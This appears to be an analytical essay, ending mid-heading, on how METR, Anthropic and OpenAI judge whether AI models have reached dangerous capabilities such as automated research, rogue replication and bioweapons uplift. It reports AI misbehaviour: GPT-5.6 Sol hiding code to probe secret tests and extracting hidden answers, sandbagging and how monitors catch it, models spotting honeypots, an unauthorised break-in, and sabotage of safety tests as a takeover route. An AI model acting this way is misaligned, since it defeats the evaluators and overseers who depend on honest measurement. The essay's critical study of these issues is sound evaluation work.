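Both dangers METR considered could arise inside a company before it releases anything, so METR tried to put an upper limit on what OpenAI might build over the following six months. It resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a different estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon and of how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. It projected each of these forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had already had a similar model internally. For each future date, it took the time horizon that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

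METR thought that most ways of making the projection would give less than 20 hours, and judged that a model at this level would still be too weak for either danger. On research, it argued that if engineers spend a tenth as long checking the AI's code as they would have spent writing it themselves, the AI cannot make them more than ten times faster, even if it writes the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would need something close to full automation, with hardly any checking. But METR expected a model with a 20-hour time horizon to fail a fifth of the time on tasks of about five hours, so its work would have to be checked. On rogue replication, METR argued that an AI would have to be much more reliable to keep its money and computers while police and fraud investigators were looking for it. METR inferred this from the software tasks and from agents' poor record in messier settings, such as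 stocking a vending machine, and not from a test of replication itself.

This not-yet claim is much more complete than Hubinger's remark that the risk from present models is low. It specifies the harms, covers unreleased models, and has a date. METR also made an exception, saying it could not rule out a break in the trend after, for example, an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

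In its assessment of GPT-5 three months earlier, METR did not tie its conclusion to a date. It concluded that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to bring either danger, and defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. A next model that was dangerous because it was far more capable would not have counted as incremental. METR recognised that this was circular and switched to calendar time. The exception for breaks in trend brings back a little of the circularity, because METR did not say how large a jump would count as a break. If OpenAI had reached 30 hours in March, METR could have blamed a break in the trend. The exception tells readers when not to rely on the claim, but they also need to know how likely a break was, and METR gave no probability.

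The claim relied on OpenAI's word as well. The company assured METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the abilities METR measured were in line with the increase in computing power;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically;
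- it did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also supplied confidential information in support of the 20-hour limit. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and was assuming they were true. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's assurances are still some evidence, since a company that makes a specific false statement to an evaluator risks being found out later. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and an auditor with access to its training records could have checked several of the assurances.

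### Does the harm require the capability?

METR acknowledged that an AI might contribute to a takeover without either precursor. The clearest example is sabotage inside an AI company. An AI that writes much of the company's code could weaken a safety test by changing a few lines, which is not a long task. METR had considered sabotage when it assessed GPT-5, but left it out this time because it had struggled to decide which kinds to cover and a convincing assessment might need much deeper access to the company.

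As far as anyone knows, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into a real system in January could not have made researchers ten times faster or supported itself independently. The break-in does not refute METR's claim about takeover, but anyone who took "low risk" to cover unauthorised attacks on real computers would have been mistaken.

How reliable a model must be also depends on the harm. Under METR's assumptions, a model with a 20-hour time horizon would complete a 40-hour task about a third of the time. A research manager could not rely on that for a project, but it might be enough for a criminal who can easily try again and can tell when an attempt has worked. A time horizon under 20 hours could therefore be good evidence that a model cannot automate research but poor evidence that it cannot break into a bank.

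### Would a dangerous model pass the test?

METR's tasks are tidier than real work because they are self-contained and a program can usually score the answers. If models do better on such tasks than in real jobs, a model that fails them would probably do even worse at work, so the failure is reassuring.

There was good evidence for this in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR also ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

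In late 2026, there was still a gap between AI models' test results and their performance on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of general ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. I would not put much weight on the exact ratios, because the METR-style horizons were estimated from the models' scores on Epoch's index rather than measured by METR, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But both comparisons suggest that test results overstate how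 well the models do real work.

A dangerous model might still fail a software test. It might speed up AI research mainly by having good ideas that people or other models turn into code, or a thousand copies of it might together achieve what one copy can't. METR's premise is plausible for AI research, which is largely programming, but less plausible for rogue replication, where an AI that is good at fraud might not need to be a good engineer.

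### Did the testers see the model's best?

A model may fail a test because the testers did not bring out its best performance. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it includes choosing the prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (pieces of text) for each attempt, its highest budget so far, and found that tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. It also tried OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, which seemed to do worse than METR's.

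METR then checked whether it had scored the model unfairly. Leaving out seven tasks that seemed faulty raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting the model's successful cheating as legitimate raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR thought this was still far from concerning. That is fair for the model it tested, but less obviously so for the projection. Multiplying the projection's worst case by the same factors gives about 17 hours without the seven tasks and about 26 hours if cheating also counts, so it stays under the 20-hour limit only if cheating is excluded. I think METR was right to exclude it, because a researcher can't use a program that works only by exploiting the scoring.

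Ordinary technical choices can also change the result. When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, it reran five models on the same tasks. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Only the scores of o3 and GPT-4o changed by a statistically significant amount, and both were lower on the new software.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR examined 81 transcripts in which it could see GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, using an AI monitor for 51 and human readers for the other 30. The monitor flagged seven, and reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of reasoning that researchers had made up to look like sandbagging. Mayo recommends this kind of check, but the monitor missed the rest of those examples, and a model trying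 not to be noticed might be harder to catch. METR had better evidence from comparing the results with other benchmarks and OpenAI's own expectations, which they matched. A sandbagging model would have had to underperform by a consistent amount across all of these. METR still called its evidence on sandbagging weak.

Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the model has to write down its plan to carry it out. METR found in 2025 that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always showed that it had used the clue. The risk of missing a plan is greater with models that can do more without writing anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this 2026 OpenAI model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. In an earlier study using the same tasks, the median prediction was that models could pass 7 minutes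 by 2028. The new estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and many of them were puzzles. But a person could decide to get a question wrong in much less than 15 minutes. Transcripts that show no sign of sandbagging are therefore weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra than they were about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

**Recognising a test.** METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was doing a METR task. In June 2026, METR (2026) saw a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reason about its test environment. In a study described in METR's *Notes* on 16 November, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake, or that a task was a honeypot, a trap that tempts them to misbehave.

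A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform in it. Students usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam, and developers reward models for high scores. But to seem both weak and well behaved, a model would have to distinguish tests of ability from tests of behaviour, which it now has a better chance of doing. Testers could respond by training a copy of the model on similar tasks and rewarding success, which would make it harder for the copy to keep hiding its abilities.

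### What happened to the projection

METR's claim was about OpenAI, but its measurements of other companies' models help show how reliable the projection was. The table gives METR's estimates through May 2026, with 95% intervals for some of them.

| Model | Developer | Published | Tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | Original | 2 h 42 min (75 to 350 min) |
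| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | February 2026 | Revised | 3 h 57 min |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | February 2026 | Revised | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | Revised | 6 h 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | Revised | About 14.5 h, corrected in March to about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | May 2026 | Revised | At least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) |

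The figures before and after January 2026 are not directly comparable, because that month METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228 and fixed or removed some of the old ones. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5, about 46% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and only 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. If we raise the projection by 46%, the worst case for April becomes about 19.6 hours instead of 13 hours 25 minutes. This conversion is rough, since the new tasks affected each model differently.

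The OpenAI models stayed well below both figures. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.3-Codex, the time horizon rose by about 65% in roughly three months. That is a doubling about every four months, which matches the faster of the two trends METR had been following. So the projection held for the models OpenAI released, but this was not a very demanding test, because METR had set the limit so that the trend would rarely exceed it. The projection also covered OpenAI's internal models, and measurements of released models cannot show whether any internal model exceeded it.

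Claude Opus 4.6 was closer. METR's first estimate, about 14.5 hours, was above the original projection, but it fell below on 3 March, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, was probably above the original projection, but its interval is too wide to show whether it was above the adjusted one. The projection was about OpenAI, so neither result could refute it. But the public has no reason to care which company builds a dangerous model first, and these results show that it would have been risky to read the projection as a limit for the whole industry.

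Even people who knew the data well were surprised by the pace. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. By early March, she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

### Was 20 hours too little?

The projection could be right and the risk judgement wrong if a model with a time horizon below 20 hours were enough for one of the dangers. The best evidence on research is METR's finding in November 2026 that the rate of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and calculates that AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential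 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

The models of late 2026 were considerably stronger than any that METR had in mind when it set the 20-hour line. If even they speed up progress by only 1.7 times, weaker ones probably did not speed up researchers tenfold. But researchers can speed up more than progress does, because progress also depends on computing power, and faster researchers don't automatically have more of it. Suppose that making researchers *s* times faster speeds up progress by a factor of *s*^α. If α is 0.5, a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress means that researchers are about 2.9 times faster. If α is 0.3, they are about 5.9 times faster, and if it is 0.2, about 14 times. METR's judgement therefore looks right unless computing power matters a great deal more than researchers do. Even then, the tenfold speed-up would have come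 from the models of late 2026, and not necessarily from a model below the 20-hour line.

I am less sure about rogue replication. There is no similar estimate of how close models have come to supporting themselves, so METR's judgement still depends on the argument that the models are too unreliable.

The 20-hour figure is also less precise than it looks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long people need. METR averages only people's successful attempts, and taking the failures into account raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's timings were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short, so a measured 20 hours could really be anything from about 9 to 46. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in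 every version of the analysis. METR therefore had a better basis for saying how fast models were improving than how many hours would be dangerous.

Equal multiples of task length do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast progress through the easy range is weak evidence that progress will continue at the same rate.

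### Too few hard tasks

Of the 228 tasks in the revised set, only five were 16 hours or longer. Such tasks are expensive to make, since several experts may each have to spend two or more working days on one, and some of those experts will fail. METR also requires each task to be self-contained, scorable by a program, and impossible to split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most work that takes people several days doesn't meet these requirements, because it involves colleagues, changing instructions and knowledge of what happened before. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the others.

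A time horizon depends mostly on the tasks at which a model succeeds about half the time. Once a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, testers learn almost nothing more from them. Suppose a model has an even chance of completing each of the five longest tasks. It will complete four or five of them 19% of the time, and one or none another 19%, so by luck alone it could easily look much stronger or weaker than it is. Repeating each task helps less than one might expect, because a model always completes or always fails many of them.

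Evaluators say that a test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells stronger ones apart. METR had seen this coming in November 2025, when it combined the best result that any AI had achieved on each task into one imaginary agent. Even this agent had a time horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR could thus be confident of measuring time horizons up to roughly that length, but the line it had drawn was at 20 hours. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" can't support a claim that a model is below 20. (Anthropic's own tests of research ability became saturated too.)

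Cheating made the problem worse. In June 2026 METR detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In one case the model hid code in its interim submissions to find out about the secret tests that would score its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

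| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The right way to score cheating depends partly on the danger being tested. A researcher who asks for a working program gains nothing from a stolen answer, but a computer attack requires finding a way around the rules.

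METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion was probably correct, but the argument for it was no longer an inability argument of the original kind, because METR had no reliable test that the model had clearly failed. METR had inferred the model's abilities partly from those of earlier models, and such an inference is least reliable when the trend breaks, which is the one case METR had excluded in November.

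### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR has since replaced the saturated set. Its latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

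If a working week is 40 hours, it is twice the 20-hour threshold METR set a year earlier. A "not yet" claim based on that threshold no longer applies to these models, though the comparison is inexact because the tasks changed. The models may still be unable to make researchers ten times faster, but METR would need a new argument to say so.

The new tasks may not last long either. If the longest time horizon is *h*, the longest that a test can measure is *H*, and *h* doubles every *D* months, the test will be saturated in

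*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months.

If the time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a test that works up to 160 hours would remain usable for about seven months, and one that works up to 400 hours for about a year. Evaluators could publish the date they expect a test to become outdated along with its results, so that readers know when to stop relying on them.

Tasks that require judgement might stay difficult for AI longer. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In another METR task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So there are again tests that the best models fail, but the danger may not require the ability they lack. AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic while public models still could not design a useful evaluation. A company's researchers can supply the judgement themselves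 and leave the rest of the work to AI, though they can't become ten times faster that way if judgement takes more than a tenth of their time.

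## The threshold for automated AI research

AI companies' researchers normally need many months to produce a much better model. If AI did the research, each improved model could speed up work on the next, and people would have less time to find and correct mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives three reasons for concern. Fast research could upset the balance of power within and between countries. Models with dangerous goals could do unlimited harm if they were also doing most of the research. Rapid progress in AI would also bring other AI risks sooner. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also quotes the company's worry that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors".

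Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which it regards as a possible early warning of the much larger acceleration it fears most. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, its August report describes an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. If ordinary progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 each year, that is between 3 and 10.5 years of progress in one year.

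### Sixteen employees

In February Anthropic was asking a narrower question, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. One of its internal test suites used scaled-down versions of its researchers' projects. The suite's designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. In another suite, where models improve machine-learning code and train small models, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. It did less well on the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, solving about 21 of 45 on average.

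The score of 0.613 didn't show that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, but it meant the test could no longer rule this out. It should also have slightly raised Anthropic's estimate of the chance that the model could do the job, because if 0.59 would have been reassuring, 0.613 should have been some cause for concern. Anthropic acknowledged "uncertainty around whether this threshold has been reached", as Transformer's *Going in blind* reported the day after the release.

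Anthropic then surveyed 16 members of its technical staff, and reported that none thought it more likely than not that better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said that the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself, lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities, and was poor at revising its plans. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic also found, with low confidence, that its models had improved at a fairly steady rate over the previous year. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

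### METR's objections

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, which gave it no reason to think the company had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question and answered too low.

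One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. The correct count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who did not say. METR called the error a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Even 16 clear answers would have revealed little, because the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. A 40% chance that the company could automate its junior researchers by May would hardly justify calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

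The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic put "ASL 4", its name for the next safety level, in the survey's title, and told respondents at the start that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor issues. If 17% of all staff had thought the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would have included none of them about one time in 20. A bigger survey was feasible, since Anthropic (2025) had surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers the previous August about how AI was changing their work.

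METR's most important objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, was that AI could make progress enormously faster without replacing researchers. People might still choose the direction of research while AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but its key survey question was only about replacement. The best evidence on acceleration was the staff's productivity estimates, and the median respondent thought they were working twice as fast. Anthropic called these figures "more modest" than those from earlier surveys of its heaviest users.

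METR also thought that Anthropic needed to justify using AI research as an early proxy for other fields. If AI could automate dangerous work in biology before it could automate AI research, a test of AI research would miss it. METR thought this unlikely, but Anthropic had given no evidence about which would come first.

### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research.

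These two findings are compatible because one is about whether the conclusion is true and the other is about whether Anthropic's evidence supports it. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 can automate research. The survey was likely to come out as it did either way, say 80% likely if the model has the ability and 95% if it does not, so the result lowers the estimate only to about 8.6%. Months of public use are more informative. If there were a 10% chance of hearing no reports of automated research if the model has the ability and a 95% chance if it does not, the lack of reports would lower the estimate to about 1%. These invented numbers show how someone can dismiss the survey and still accept the conclusion.

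The better evidence came too late to help with the decision to release the model. METR completed its review in late April, nearly three months after the release. By then Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A model has no record of safe public use before its release, and a model kept internal will never have one. For decisions about release and internal use, Anthropic needed the evidence that METR found inadequate.

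### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the threshold had changed so that a model would cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace of progress. In its new risk report, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga (2026). It did not think its research was twice as fast, and it still rated the risk as low. But it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios).

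Anthropic's new test, CoBench, uses problems that its staff had already solved. It measures how often a model finds a problem's root cause, and leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. The company thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the internal Model 2.

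Model 2 was clearly below 85%. But the 85% threshold is the company's judgement, as the 0.6 was in February. CoBench also does not agree well with other measures. Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor, even though the choice of problems put the predecessor at a disadvantage. Model 2 scored 12.5 points more than Mythos 5, but on Anthropic's index of general ability its lead equalled only about a month of progress. And because CoBench tests whether AI can replace researchers, it can't show whether AI has doubled their pace.

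According to Mowshowitz, many Anthropic engineers were beginning to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. In February, by the company's count, nobody had thought this likely.

Anthropic was less sure about the doubling than its public report suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording, "but not yet by a factor of 2", with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

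Anthropic's public statement was probably true, if its central estimate was right. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean a clear gap, and 1.97 is too close to 2 for anyone to measure the difference. A rule-out requires a model to fall clearly short of the threshold. Anthropic's best guess in August was that its models were just under it, which is why METR could find it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

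### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind would judge the same speed

In February 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model "that was instrumental in creating itself", according to Transformer. But the model's system card put it below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI research, which requires a model to help every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. Both statements can be true, because a model can be instrumental in one project without helping every researcher that much. Google DeepMind also puts Gemini 4 Argon below both of its own thresholds for AI research.

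OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High threshold for cyberattacks, but it applied the precautions because it could not rule this out. If Anthropic had followed the same rule for research in February, the score of 0.613 would have triggered stronger protections unless better evidence ruled the ability out. That would have been expensive if the model was as limited as METR believed, but the expense would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to find better evidence than a survey of 16 people.

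The same level of automation could also cross one of the three companies' thresholds but not another's. If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at a company and writes most of its code, its researchers probably have something like a mid-career engineer to help them, so the company would have crossed OpenAI's High threshold. It would be just short of Anthropic's. Whether it would have crossed Google DeepMind's depends on whether a near-doubling is "substantial". A company that says it has not reached its threshold for AI research may therefore be further along than one that says it has.

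### Measuring the pace of progress

The most direct way to refute Anthropic's claim would be to show that its progress has doubled because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

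That interval is too wide to show whether the true figure is above 2, though a rough calculation gives about a 40% chance that it is. The estimate also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

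It is also hard to determine how much of the acceleration AI caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80%. If that guess is right, AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7 times, which is below 2. But Anthropic's policy can also be read as requiring only that the pace has doubled and that AI plausibly caused much of the increase. On that reading, a total speedup of 2.0 times would cross the threshold even if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration.

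Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the earlier period that METR used as its baseline. If AI had sped them up even slightly by then, the increase over the pace without AI is larger than 1.9. The measure also lags, because it averages over a year in which the pace may have been rising. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so the measure could show a doubling some months after it happened.

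Other researchers can't check much of this, and they have no way to recalculate the 80%. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason if one fears an AI race. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it described what it had to leave out.

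### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's September estimate that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development is easier to follow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of several measures meant to help the public see what happens inside AI companies.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 items, 378 of them in the most detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads"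 a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The obvious weakness is that Claude was rating Claude. If the rater tends to exaggerate what AI contributes, the investigator may well do the same, so using two copies of Claude doesn't remove the error. People could rate a random sample of the tasks to see how often they agree with Claude's ratings.

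Even an accurate share would not be enough to determine how fast research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if checking the AI's work takes up much of the time it saves. A share of 26% is therefore consistent with the pace of research having doubled or having hardly changed. A rise to 90% would be good evidence that Claude was close to replacing the researchers, but Anthropic has not said what share would make it withdraw "not yet".

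Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported in its June essay *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers was producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa on LessWrong shows why. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on work other than writing code, and each useful piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before. Even if writing code took no time, they could produce only twice as much useful code. An eightfold increase would mean they were also writing a lot of code that wasn't worth the effort before.

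### Asking people, or running an experiment

Staff surveys are quick, and employees know about failures that no benchmark would reveal. Anthropic could easily fix the faults that METR found in the wording and the choice of answers. It would be harder to fix people's poor judgement of their own speed, which misled the programmers in METR's 2025 trial. METR especially doubted that people who had not used a model for long could judge what it might do with better tools. Some of the February respondents had been using earlier versions of Opus 4.6. Employees may also gain from a release that their answers could delay.

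A controlled trial avoids relying on such impressions. Anthropic could list a few hundred research tasks, randomly choose which ones people may use AI for, and compare how long the two groups of tasks take. A large enough trial could refute a claim that AI makes researchers less than twice as fast. But researchers who depend on AI may refuse to work without it, or may keep their most important tasks out of the trial. Those who take part may be out of practice at working without AI, which would make it look more helpful than it is. The trial would also miss projects that people attempt only because AI makes them much less work. Above all, it would measure how fast researchers work and not how fast research progresses, which also depends on computing power.

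Experiments can also test the judgement that staff said Opus 4.6 lacked. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This is a useful early sign because a model that chose well at every step would need little direction. But choosing one step in a project that a person has already planned is much easier than planning the project.

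Anthropic could make its claim refutable by combining these measures. It would have to say in advance which index and baseline it will use, how it will estimate AI's share of the acceleration, and what result counts as a doubling. It could then say "not yet" only when the whole confidence interval was below 2, and "crossed" only when the whole interval was above 2. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the answer in November would have been "we don't know". Anthropic would have had to decide beforehand which protections to apply in that case. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They could do the calculation, provided Anthropic let them publish the result.

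## The thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic had already faced this kind of uncertainty in May 2025, when it could not tell whether a new model would help people make biological weapons and applied stronger protections anyway. OpenAI did the same two months later. In 2026 it took the same step for cyberattacks, first at the threshold it calls High and then at Critical, its highest. As late as April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had said that even without safeguards, the company's best models "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in either field. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

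### The early biology trials

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest used only the internet. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

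The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the results of a similar exercise the same month. Twelve teams of three each had up to 80 hours over seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. Experts then rated how workable the plans were. They found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI, and considered none viable.

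Both results were reassuring about the models of 2023, mainly because people using them still did badly. They were weaker evidence that AI made no difference. RAND had only four teams without AI, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had corrected for making many statistical comparisons at once, which makes a real effect harder to detect. This correction is standard when researchers want to announce a discovery, because it reduces the risk of a false positive. But a company that wants to show its product is safe should worry more about missing a real effect than about a false positive.

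### Anthropic stops ruling it out

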